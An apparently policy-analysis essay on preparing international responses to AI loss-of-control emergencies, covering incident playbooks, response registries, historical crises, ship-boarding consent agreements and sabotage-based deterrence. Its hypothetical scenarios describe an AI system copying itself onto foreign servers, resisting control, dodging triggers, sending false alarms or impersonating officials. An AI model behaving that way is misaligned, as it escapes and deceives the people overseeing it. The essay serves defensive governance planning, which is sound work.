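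Officials can tolerate a few false alarms a decade if each one disconnects a single data centre for an afternoon, but not if each one shuts down a power grid. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses this difference to separate two kinds of measures in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework he calls preliminary. "Circuit-breakers", like the rule that halts stock trading after a sharp fall in prices, act automatically, and people can reset them quickly. Officials authorise escalatory measures one at a time, at higher political levels as the measures become more drastic, and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

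Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. The mildest measures affect at most about one data centre, the next class restricts critical infrastructure such as computer networks, and the most severe measures shut down infrastructure widely, including electricity. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most severe class, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

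He would use circuit-breakers for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, and escalation against a system that resists control. This distinction is hard to apply in the first few hours, when nobody may know which is happening. His framework leaves out the detection and verification needed to find out. A playbook could avoid the problem by sorting actions according to how much harm a mistake would do. Reversible actions that would do little harm if mistaken would start automatically, whether or not the system is resisting control, and those that could do more harm would wait for a person to decide.

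Each country should name one official to declare an emergency and keep a deputy on duty at all hours. A committee would bring back the delay that the playbook is meant to remove. The official could declare the emergency first and have governments review the decision within two days. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a similar arrangement, in which the director-general can change a compute threshold before the council approves it.

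The official also needs the legal power to act. Chatham House recommends that governments create emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions they define in advance. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict their operations and open international channels. Courts would limit these powers, and governments would have to be open about how they used them. An international body can write model legislation, but each parliament has to pass its own version, and this could easily take longer than writing the playbook.

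Governments also have to decide what happens if somebody does not answer. Gruetzemacher raises an extreme case in a footnote, where nobody can reach the people who control critical infrastructure and there may need to be a protocol for shutting it down without further orders. A much milder rule would be enough for most incidents. For example, a cloud company that receives an authenticated warning from a partner government could freeze the listed accounts for twelve hours unless its own government objects.

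Deciding when to end the emergency is hard. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting restrictions before removing the threat brings the original danger back. But a government that must first prove the threat is gone may never manage to, and it may come to like its emergency powers. One compromise is to let the powers lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them, while keeping particular machines disconnected until a joint technical team clears them.

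### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose that at 02:00 on a Saturday, an AI system belonging to a company in country A starts copying itself onto rented servers in countries B and C. All three governments want to help. The times in the table are invented and are given in hours since the copying began.

| Step completed | Without a playbook | With a playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Company's engineers notice unusual activity | 6 | 6 |
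| Engineers confirm that the system is copying itself | 10 | 10 |
| Company tells its government | 20 | 11 |
| Country A declares an emergency and reaches B and C | 34 | 12 |
| B and C order cloud companies to freeze the accounts | 58 | 13 |
| Cloud companies finish freezing them | 62 | 17 |

Without a playbook, the company's lawyers and executives spend ten hours discussing whether to report. Officials in A need another 14 hours to agree that this is an emergency and find the right people abroad, and B and C then take a day to work out which of their laws apply. With a playbook, the engineer on duty calls a number without asking the lawyers. An official in A checks whether the report meets the trigger, and B and C issue orders that their own lawyers approved months earlier.

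The playbook cuts decision time from 48 hours to three. It doesn't shorten the other 14 hours, which are spent noticing the problem, confirming it and freezing the accounts.

How much a playbook helps depends on how fast the system spreads. If the number of copies doubles every eight hours, then with a playbook there are about four copies when the freeze is complete, and without one there are more than 200. If the number doubles every hour, a playbook can't contain the incident, because there are already about 1,000 copies when the engineers confirm the problem, and about 130,000 by hour 17.

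Now suppose nobody in B answers the phone on Saturday and the playbook has no rule for that case. Staff return at 09:00 on Monday, hour 55. They need an hour to issue the order and the cloud companies need four to carry it out, so the freeze in B is complete at hour 60, only two hours sooner than with no playbook. The twelve-hour default freeze would help only until Sunday morning, a day before B's staff return. To avoid nearly all of the delay, the rule would have to renew the freeze automatically until B's government responds.

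The governments could also save four hours by freezing the accounts on suspicion at hour 6, while the engineers keep checking. The response would then finish at hour 13. Some of the freezes would be mistakes, so all of them would have to be short, and innocent customers would probably need compensation.

A playbook agreed among these three countries can't remove other delays. If a copy reaches country D, which never joined, the others have to persuade its government or consider acting without its consent. The developer may also take far longer than ten hours to understand what has happened, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. If the playbook required the developer to confirm the problem first, the countries would then respond much too late.

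### Agreements kept ready for after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues put more weight on agreements that diplomats draft now and governments adopt once a crisis has made them willing. Such a draft isn't binding until then, so in the example above it would have changed nothing on Saturday, although it might have helped the three governments agree on rules to prevent a repeat.

Wilkinson and colleagues give three conditions for a ready-made agreement to work. Governments must settle its core in advance, including its scope, main obligations and wording, how members will implement it and, in general terms, how they will deal with violations. The rest must be adjustable, so that leaders can choose the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later. Governments must also be ready to use existing enforcement bodies, alone or alongside new ones.

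The condition about the core is hard to meet, because governments usually find obligations and compliance hardest to agree on. Wilkinson and colleagues make it easier by leaving detailed questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until governments approve the agreement and bring it into force. That would help diplomats finish a draft, but it would also move some of the hardest bargaining into the crisis.

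Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. These coolants had replaced chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. They write that an American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, and that this sped up the eventual agreement. Informal talks alongside the official negotiations also let countries explore ideas without committing themselves.

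Kigali was too slow to be a strong precedent for an emergency. Countries first proposed an amendment in 2009, agreed in November 2015 to work towards one, and adopted it in October 2016. It took effect in January 2019. Even with an existing treaty, a fund to help poorer members and years of drafts, they needed more than three years to get from serious negotiation to binding law. They also weren't responding to a sudden disaster, so Kigali provides little evidence about how governments would use a draft after one.

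Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that international organisations write their own emergency procedures, which they can use without waiting for states to reach consensus. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. The UN's office for digital technologies could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. Wilkinson and colleagues also want national AI institutes to form joint rapid-response teams, starting with allies that already share intelligence. They expect multilateral forums to be too slow for the emergency itself, but these forums would supply the shared terms and red lines that officials use in private talks during it.

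### Mengesha's registry of planned responses

Governments that aren't ready to agree on joint actions could start by telling one another what each would do alone. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for this purpose, which a public authority would run as follows:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members chooses a set of scenarios and describes the harm each could cause.
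2. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans in a standard format. Each filing gives the threshold for acting, the intended actions and the resources set aside for them.
3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. The participants practise their responses, and the panel updates the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

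Comparing the plans can expose a problem that nobody would find by reading only their own. For example, if an AI system copied itself onto rented servers, the developer's plan might be to ask the cloud company to suspend the accounts. The cloud company might plan to wait for an order from the regulator, and the regulator might plan to issue one once the developer has confirmed the facts. But the developer can't confirm anything without the cloud company's records, which the company releases only on the regulator's order. All three organisations would end up waiting for one another, even though each plan looks sensible by itself.

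Mengesha thinks openness about plans might improve coordination substantially even if no one is legally bound to follow them. He would still reward good plans, for example with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Participants could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bonds would have to be large, because a developer that expects to lose $200 million by suspending its main model for a week won't do so to save a $20 million bond.

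He considers a global registry unrealistic for now, because rival governments want to hide their capabilities and weaknesses. He would start with a registry within one country, between two friendly ones such as the United States and Britain, or in a single industry. If the first registries use compatible procedures, governments can connect them later. An international body could help at this stage by publishing a common format and a shared set of scenarios, which would require far less agreement than a treaty.

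Mengesha also expects some participants to file detailed plans that they can't carry out and don't intend to. Officials could mistake a full registry for real preparation, and companies might persuade the panel to leave out scenarios that would be expensive to prepare for. Exercises are the main protection against the first two problems, since it is hard for a company to fake a night-time contact when someone calls the number.

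### What governments would have to be able to do

A playbook may also include actions that nobody is able to perform. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a pilot study of what governments would need in severe AI emergencies. Their scenarios cover loss of control, people using AI to concentrate power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They chose scenarios that differed as much as possible rather than the most likely ones.

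For each capability, such as containing an AI system already in use, they first judged whether it was relevant to a scenario, then whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how effective the capability would be and how much harm it would do to others.

The paper identified 65 capabilities but rated only 13, each at most twice, so the results mostly illustrate the method. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the rest, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. At 99% each, about one response in nine would still fail. Failures in a real emergency would often share a cause, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that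 a government with most of the necessary capabilities could be much less prepared than it looks.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities that Mengesha and colleagues tried. But when they counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a system in use. Good coordination seems to help in most emergencies, but not enough to end them.

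Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check their existing relationships with developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators. Both steps cost little and need no treaty. Their method does not set triggers, so a government would have to combine it with something like Gruetzemacher's classes to produce a playbook.

### China's emergency system

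China already has a general structure that an AI playbook could fit into. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. Officials first prepare for emergencies and try to prevent them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally help the affected area rebuild. Officials have used this structure for natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that a national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

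In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI. The guidelines divide incidents into ten types and four levels of severity and recommend protocols for each phase. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's AI safety rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and they suggest exercises based on past incidents and near misses. They focus mostly on prevention, which they compare to building codes that stop fires from starting rather than to fire escapes.

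This makes a joint plan with China somewhat easier to imagine. American and Chinese negotiators could leave each country's emergency procedures alone and agree only on what happens when one government passes information or a request to the other. For example, an American official who receives a warning at China's highest level needs to know which American measures it should trigger. Chinese officials would need to know which of their own measures an American warning should trigger. Technical staff could draft a table matching warning levels to measures in weeks, but the two governments would take much longer to decide which measures to include.

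### Three past crises

Wilkinson and colleagues studied three crises outside AI to find out when a shock leads to better international rules. They chose one in which governments intervened heavily, one that a loose network handled and one in which countries improvised.

| Crisis | In place beforehand | Main response | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | Emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts | Financial Stability Board, Basel III rules on bank capital, tighter US regulation |
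| WannaCry, 2017 | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre; informal contacts between companies and officials | Companies and officials shared information; one researcher stopped the spread | Centralised British cyber response, clearer norms, few international rules |
| COVID-19 | WHO and its emergency rules | Countries mostly followed separate policies | A Pandemic Agreement with many weak or non-binding provisions |

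In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had money, legal powers and experience of working together, so they could act without first creating an international authority. The reforms that followed included the kind of automatic trigger a playbook needs. Regulators now score the largest banks and apply stricter supervision and capital requirements to any bank above a threshold. But rich countries wrote most of the new rules, and poorer countries that had suffered from the crisis had little say.

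WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment. In a single day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Some hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. That evening an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering an internet address that the software checked.

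The NHS's experience also shows the risk of leaving a plan unrehearsed. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it with local organisations. When the attack came, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response.

An emergency declaration with few actions attached may prompt little response, as happened with COVID-19. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. It met again a week later, and the director-general declared one on 30 January. Many governments did little until March. WHO could not compel them to do more, and national policies ranged from Sweden's mostly voluntary measures to China's strict controls.

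From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues infer four conditions for a successful response: the harm falls on all the major powers alike, capable institutions already exist, people understand what is happening, and someone has enough recognised authority to act quickly. They think the response to the financial crisis met all four, and that the response to WannaCry succeeded within Britain for similar reasons. COVID-19 had the scale and urgency to bring countries together but lacked the other conditions.

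Three cases are too few to show which of the four conditions matter. If the financial crisis met all of them and COVID-19 did not, any one could explain the difference. So could other factors, such as governments being able to stop a bank run with money but not a virus. The condition about institutions also needs to be more precise. WHO existed before COVID-19 and had detailed emergency rules, while the G20 had no power to enforce anything in 2008. National authorities with real powers mattered most in the financial crisis, and they already knew their foreign counterparts. A playbook that connects national officials fits this evidence better than a new central body would.

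Mengesha and colleagues cite the same three cases as evidence that governments built their response networks during the crises. Wilkinson and colleagues' account is mostly evidence against this, since the central banks, the finance ministries and Britain's cyber security centre all existed before the crises.

None of the three crises involved an opponent that studied the response and changed its behaviour to defeat it. WannaCry had human authors, but the software kept checking the same internet address after they released it, which let one researcher stop it. An AI system that resisted control might avoid triggering the response, send false alarms or impersonate the official on duty. Governments would need to authenticate messages without relying on networks the system might have entered.

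Most of the achievements in these cases also came after the worst was over. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank, collapsed on 15 September 2008. Six central banks cut interest rates together on 8 October, G20 leaders first met in mid-November, and governments created the Financial Stability Board the following April. Regulators agreed on the Basel III rules in 2010. This is a respectable pace for repairing a financial system, but after a successful AI takeover there might be no governments able to repair anything. The cases support preparing institutions in advance, but they provide little evidence about whether better rules would arrive in time.

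### Plans for the wrong crisis

Planners often prepare for the emergency they already have in mind. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not anticipate how far people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism. The British risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which could exclude the AI emergencies that take longest to prepare for.

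Mengesha and colleagues try to reduce this problem by varying the scenarios and looking for capabilities that help in many of them. A tested list of contacts is useful whether an AI system has escaped, attacked a power grid or helped someone make a weapon. Triggers are harder to generalise, because a vague one leads to arguments and a precise one may miss something new. A playbook could therefore let the official on duty declare an emergency on judgement alone, but allow only short, reversible actions until someone confirms that a specific trigger applies.

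### Plans that people ignore

People may also abandon a plan when following it becomes expensive. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and eight had not done so by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The companies broke or changed these voluntary promises outside an emergency. The pressure to abandon a plan would be much greater if it required a company to switch off its main product while its rivals kept operating.

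Automatic action helps because someone has to take responsibility for stopping the response, whereas otherwise everyone can wait for someone else to start it. Governments can also make exercises realistic enough to expose empty promises. For example, a foreign government could send a cloud company an unannounced warning, and officials from both countries could time how long the company takes to freeze a test account. If the company fails, the governments find out while they can still do something about it. Regular exercises would also give each government some evidence that the others will act, which a signed document alone does not provide.

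Exercises can't reproduce the fear and commercial losses of a real emergency, so good results in exercises are only moderate evidence of what would happen in one. Governments should trust a plan most when following it requires little sacrifice and the people who carry it out don't have to rely on a minister being brave.

### Plans that reveal too much

A government that files its plans tells others when it will act and what it cannot do. Mengesha acknowledges that companies and states often prefer to stay vague because this preserves their freedom and bargaining power. A rival that knows the exact threshold for an emergency can keep its activities just below it. An AI system that obtains the plan could do the same.

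Mengesha and colleagues reply that a capable adversary could work out a government's weaknesses anyway, and that the benefit of finding them outweighs the risk. This argument is more convincing for broad weaknesses than for exact thresholds and security procedures. An adversary might guess that a country has no legal power to suspend a cloud account, but would find it much harder to guess which pattern of network traffic triggers an alarm.

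Governments can coordinate without sharing everything. Partners need to know who can send a warning, how to authenticate it, what they have agreed to do and when the measures end, but usually not how the sender detected the problem. Scenarios are easier to share than plans because they can describe possible threats without including intelligence about real ones. Mengesha would give participants different levels of access for similar reasons.

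If the United States and China each kept their planned emergency measures secret, either might see the other disconnecting its data centres or military networks and conclude that an attack was coming. The two governments could reduce this danger by telling each other in advance which defensive measures they might take at home, even if they kept the triggers secret.

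## Legitimacy granted in advance for fast national action

Emergency measures are much harder to get accepted when they reach into another country. Suppose an AI system has escaped onto servers abroad and is spreading. A government with only hours to stop it can't persuade dozens of others first, and if it acts anyway, the country that hosts the servers may mistake the operation for an attack. A slow institution could provide ex ante legitimacy by settling years earlier which kinds of action other states will accept, and under what conditions.

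An action is legitimate, as the term is used here, if other governments think it justified and therefore go along with it, or at least don't punish it. Legality means that the law permits the action, and capability means that a government can carry it out. Actions often have some of these properties but not all three. In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the *So San*, a freighter registered in Cambodia, in the Arabian Sea. As Ahlström (2005) recounts in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, the boarding party found 15 North Korean missiles under sacks of cement, and the Spanish handed the ship to the United States. The Americans were easily capable of keeping the missiles, but they let the ship go because Yemen had bought the missiles and no law forbade the sale.

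An advance agreement can help a government distinguish an operation to contain an AI system from an attack. Suppose foreign agents disable one of a government's data centres, and the government thinks it equally likely that they were containing an escaped AI system or starting an attack. Suppose also that the two countries have agreed that anyone containing an AI system must immediately send a notice with technical evidence. If 90% of genuine containments come with a notice and only 20% of attacks do, receiving one raises the chance of a genuine containment from 50% to about 82%, and not receiving one lowers it to about 11%. If attackers could easily fake the evidence, they would send notices just as often, and receiving one would leave the chance at 50%.

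Governments can approve an action early in several ways, which leave different amounts of work for the day of the emergency.

| Form | What states settle beforehand | What remains for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Advance consent | One state may act against things under another's jurisdiction | Whether the facts fit, and any right to refuse |
| Standing authorisation | A common body may order action | That body's decision |
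| Agreed criteria or red lines | Certain events would justify action | Who judges the facts, and who acts |
| Reporting and review | Whoever acts must explain itself afterwards | Everything except the explanation |

### Consent by silence at sea

The best working example of advance consent comes from shipping. In international waters, only the country whose flag a ship flies normally has authority over it, so foreign navies need that country's permission to search it. Getting permission used to mean going through diplomatic channels, which Taipei Times (2004) describes as unwieldy and time-consuming.

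In May 2003 the United States and ten other countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for intercepting shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That October they seized centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Boese explains in *Proliferation Security Initiative Advances* that the seizure depended on luck, because the ship's owner was a German company, which the German government could ask to divert the ship to an Italian port. If the ship had belonged to an uncooperative country, there might have been no lawful way to seize the parts.

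The United States therefore negotiated boarding agreements with countries that register many ships. It modelled them on existing agreements against drug smuggling, according to the State Department's *Ship Boarding Agreements*. Several treat a country's silence as consent after a set time. Boese reports a two-hour limit for Liberia, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reports the same for Panama.

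| Country | Signed | If it does not answer a request |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | February 2004 | Consent after two hours |
| Panama | May 2004 | Consent after two hours |
| Marshall Islands | August 2004 | Consent to a search four hours after acknowledging the request |
| Belize | August 2005 | After two hours, a second attempt at contact, then a check of the ship's papers, then a search |
| Bahamas | August 2008 | No consent by silence |

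The State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) settles in advance how the United States can board Marshallese ships. An American officer who suspects a ship sends its position and the grounds for suspicion to a designated official, whose office must be able to respond at any hour. The official can permit the search, take part in it, have Marshallese officers do it instead, or refuse. If the official acknowledges the request but does not answer it within the next four hours, the Americans may board the ship, question the crew and search the cargo. They still need an explicit answer before they can detain the ship, and the Marshall Islands keeps the primary right to prosecute.

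Belize gave away less in the *Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005), which lets its officials ask for more time and requires the Americans to send a comprehensive report after any search. The *Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (2008) requires the Bahamas to confirm or deny a ship's nationality within two hours, but boarding still depends on an explicit answer. Whoever conducts a search must also provide a remedy for damage if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify the search. Both clauses would be useful in an AI agreement, since wrongly suspending a company's servers could cost it a great deal.

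Governments don't extend this trust to every subject. In a declaration in the Dutch government's treaty database at Overheid.nl, Belize requires express written consent before anyone boards its ships under a Caribbean agreement on drug trafficking. It may have accepted silence as consent in searches for weapons of mass destruction because the danger is greater and the searches are rarer. If so, AI emergencies are a promising subject for the same kind of clause.

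The boarding agreements also have a weakness that AI negotiators should avoid. The clock starts only when the official acknowledges the request, so the official can stall by not acknowledging it, and a communications failure has the same effect. An AI agreement could instead start the clock when the request arrives at an agreed address.

These agreements can take effect and spread quickly. The United States and the Marshall Islands applied theirs from the day they signed it, more than three months before it entered into force. Under the *Ship Boarding Agreement with Panama* (2004), Panama can extend the same rights to other countries, which join by sending a notice. Either side can immediately revoke those extended rights by written notice, which would be a bad clause to copy for emergencies that last days.

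It is less clear how much the agreements achieved. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) records early criticism that the initiative's effectiveness would be hard to measure. Shipping analysts told the Taipei Times that the US was already stopping and searching ships at will. If they were right, the agreement with Liberia made searches more acceptable but not much more common. All five countries in the table are small and friendly to the United States. China and Russia questioned the legality of interceptions. Russia joined the initiative later in 2004, but China never did.

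### Standing authorisation in Africa

A shared body with a standing right to intervene could act in countries that would never sign a bilateral boarding agreement. African states have gone furthest in creating such rights.

Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. In *The end of humanitarian intervention*, ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute, calls these powers unprecedented. But the right applies only "pursuant to a decision of the Assembly", which consists of the heads of state and government. The treaty settles in advance that intervention can be justified, but the slow step, getting the Assembly's decision, still has to happen during the emergency.

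Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022) notes that the Union had not used Article 4(h) more than twenty years after the Act came into force. It came closest over Burundi, where political killings were increasing in 2015. That December, the Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 and said it would ask the Assembly of heads of state to invoke Article 4(h) if Burundi refused to admit the force. Burundi refused, and about six weeks later the Assembly decided to send a delegation for talks instead.

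African Union members accepted intervention in advance under Article 4(h) of the Union's Constitutive Act, but it may still need the UN Security Council's authorisation. Article 53(1) of the UN Charter requires that authorisation for enforcement action by regional organisations, and lawyers dispute how the rule applies to Article 4(h). The legal scholar Svicevic also describes a protocol that would widen the grounds for intervention but had not come into force when he wrote.

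The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) reduced the problem by delegating the decision to a council. Its forces had already intervened in Liberia in 1990, Sierra Leone in 1997 and Guinea-Bissau in 1999, according to UNECA's *ECOWAS*. Members then adopted ECOWAS's *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention Management Resolution Peace Keeping* (1999) to build on that experience and give the system a permanent structure. The protocol's triggers include the overthrow or attempted overthrow of an elected government. The council has nine members and can authorise a military mission by a two-thirds vote, so no single country has a veto.

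The Gambia's 2016 election crisis tested this arrangement. President Yahya Jammeh lost the election of 1 December and conceded, but rejected the result on 9 December. On 17 December, West African leaders resolved to take all necessary measures to enforce the result. On 19 January 2017 the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for help, and Senegalese troops crossed the border. Jammeh left the country two days later.

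The intervention was quick and almost bloodless, but the protocol was only one reason. Barrow, whom other governments recognised as president, gave his consent by requesting it. The Security Council unanimously backed ECOWAS's efforts on the day the troops crossed, although its resolution put political means first and did not authorise force. Senegal also surrounds The Gambia on land and had a far stronger army. Even with these advantages, 41 days passed between Jammeh's rejection of the result and the arrival of troops.

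The ECOWAS protocol authorising intervention in advance achieved little in Niger. Soldiers overthrew the elected president on 26 July 2023, which plainly met the protocol's condition for intervention. Four days later, ECOWAS gave them a week to restore him or face possible military force. They didn't restore him, and ECOWAS never sent troops. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, all under military rule, left the organisation in January 2025. GPPi, a Berlin policy institute, argues in *ECOWAS in Crisis* (2025) that ECOWAS must restore its legitimacy and dispel perceptions of double standards. A standing authorisation apparently loses value each time the organisation threatens to use it and doesn't, or uses it against some members and not others.

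### Red lines and explanations afterwards

States could agree on criteria without giving anyone the power to apply them, which is easier to negotiate. Chesterman regards the lack of red lines as the main gap in global AI governance, particularly for systems that people could neither control nor contain. He also wants rules that let people trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. Such rules would help establish legitimacy in a crisis, because a government can judge a foreign operation more fairly if it knows whose system the operation was meant to stop.

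The African Union's record suggests that clear criteria are not enough. The crimes in Article 4(h) have detailed definitions in international criminal law, yet the Union has not acted on them. Vague criteria would be worse, since every government could interpret them in its own favour. Officials can check whether a playbook's trigger for an escaped system has been met, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a training run is about to produce superintelligence. Advance approval will therefore probably be easier to get for containing escaped systems than for striking projects that merely look dangerous.

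At a minimum, states could accept a duty to explain their actions, as they already do when they use force in self-defence. The UN Charter requires them to report such force to the Security Council immediately, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice treated the lack of a report as possible evidence that a state did not believe its own claim of self-defence. The Council rarely passes judgement on these reports, however, so an AI agreement would need a designated reviewer and a deadline. Whoever shut down an AI system would also have to preserve a copy of its logs where possible, because reviewers could not otherwise check after the shutdown whether it had been dangerous.

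### What Security Council approval changes

All this holds only if approval affects what other states do. Political scientists have studied that question mostly by looking at the Security Council, whose approval comes closest to being accepted worldwide as a sign of legitimacy.

Ian Hurd, in *After Anarchy* (2007), treats legitimacy as a belief that people ought to obey an institution, and examines how Libya weakened that belief. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 for refusing to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that the sanctions were unfair, and African governments increasingly agreed. In June 1998 they resolved to stop observing the ban on flights unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. Two months later, both accepted a trial in the Netherlands. The Council's legal powers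 hadn't changed, but fewer governments were willing to carry out its orders.

Erik Voeten's *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005) offers a less idealistic explanation, arguing that governments value approval mainly because it shows that the major powers have agreed not to resist. Alexander Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) argues that because Council members have different interests, their approval of an intervention shows leaders and voters elsewhere that it probably isn't a cover for one country's ambitions.

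The two American-led wars against Iraq fit these explanations. The Council approved the 1991 war, and allies paid about $54 billion of its roughly $61 billion cost. In 2003 the United States went to war without Council approval and paid for most of it itself, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops cross the country. But Iraq had invaded Kuwait before the first war, and many governments doubted the reasons given for the second. The Council tends to approve actions that other states would have supported anyway, so the effect of its vote is hard to isolate.

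In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (2004), Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found that Security Council support added as much as nine points to the rise in an American president's approval rating in disputes between 1945 and 2001. The finding concerns voters in the country using force, so we can infer little from it about how a rival's generals would react.

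These studies also concern approval that members gave after examining a particular crisis. If Thompson is right about information, approval given years earlier for a whole class of actions is worth less, because members could not have examined the evidence. If Voeten is right, early approval could work nearly as well, provided the major powers still intend to honour it. An AI agreement would therefore need current evidence for each action, and regular exercises or renewals to show that the promise not to resist still holds.

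### Acting at home, by request and abroad

A government can usually shut down a data centre on its own territory without asking anyone. The shutdown might still hurt other countries, whose hospitals or banks may depend on the same machines. Foreign owners could also sue under investment treaties, and a cautious lawyer might delay the order for that reason. Governments could agree beforehand that a short shutdown under stated conditions would not breach those treaties, and decide who would compensate innocent customers. Arranging such an agreement would be a modest task for an international body, and more likely to succeed than trying to establish a new right of intervention.

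The boarding agreements are a useful but inexact model for servers abroad, because they apply in international waters and a data centre stands on some country's soil. No government will readily let foreign agents enter buildings on its territory merely because an official missed a message. A government might accept something like the playbook's twelve-hour default freeze, because its own law would supply the consent and its own companies would carry out the freeze.

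The silence period would have to be much shorter than at sea. A navy following a freighter loses nothing by waiting four hours, but an AI system that doubles its copies every hour would have 16 times as many by then. For a brief suspension, negotiators might set the period at ten minutes, or let the suspension begin at once and give the host a right to cancel it. They should require an explicit answer before anyone deletes a system or seizes hardware, as the Marshall Islands does before anyone detains a ship.

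The UN Charter forbids a state from using force against a site in another country without that country's consent, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. If an escaped AI system were crippling a country's power grid, that country might have a claim of self-defence, though the state hosting the servers might not be responsible for the attack. The claim is much weaker against a training run that could become dangerous next month.

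Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in June 1981 shows how states tend to treat preventive attacks. Twelve days later, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn it, but Israel suffered few lasting penalties. Later research on Iraqi records indicates, however, that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme. A strike on an AI project could likewise lead the survivors to move to smaller, hidden sites.

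A treaty could change this legal position only for its members. Scher and colleagues expect a determined coalition led by the US and China to bring other developers into their agreement or suppress their work. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another for disrupting a forbidden project, but they cannot consent on behalf of a country that never joined. Their approval would reassure bystanders but might not stop the target from retaliating. That might be enough against a small country with one large data centre, but relying on it against a nuclear power would be very dangerous.

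### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs nobody's approval. They argue that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence first, and that each could sabotage the other's project by infiltrating it, launching cyberattacks or, at the extreme, firing missiles at its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

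A government can prepare to sabotage a rival's AI project quickly because it doesn't need a treaty or a vote. But the threat deters only if rivals believe it. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, each side must be confident that the other takes superintelligence seriously, that it will try to stop a project, and that the attempt would either succeed or lead to total war. He notes that states have rarely carried out preventive strikes, even with strong reasons to, and that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

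Mowshowitz is also unsure that sabotage would gain much time. The proposal's supporters expect a well-resourced effort to delay a project by months, but he doubts even that, because AI systems increasingly do and check the work themselves, which leaves human saboteurs fewer chances to interfere. A delay of months would be valuable in a takeoff lasting days, but the saboteurs would have to succeed before the takeoff began. They would be acting on a forecast and could not point to an escaped system to justify the sabotage.

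Deterrence by sabotage needs some of the same preparation as legitimacy granted in advance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want a clear ladder of escalation, a distinction between acceptable and destabilising projects, AI-assisted inspections, and data centres built far from cities. Rivals can signal some of this separately, but the line between acceptable and destabilising projects is much clearer if they agree on it. The biggest difference between the two approaches is that under deterrence alone, a state that crosses the line has not already agreed that a limited response would be justified, and may feel obliged to strike back.

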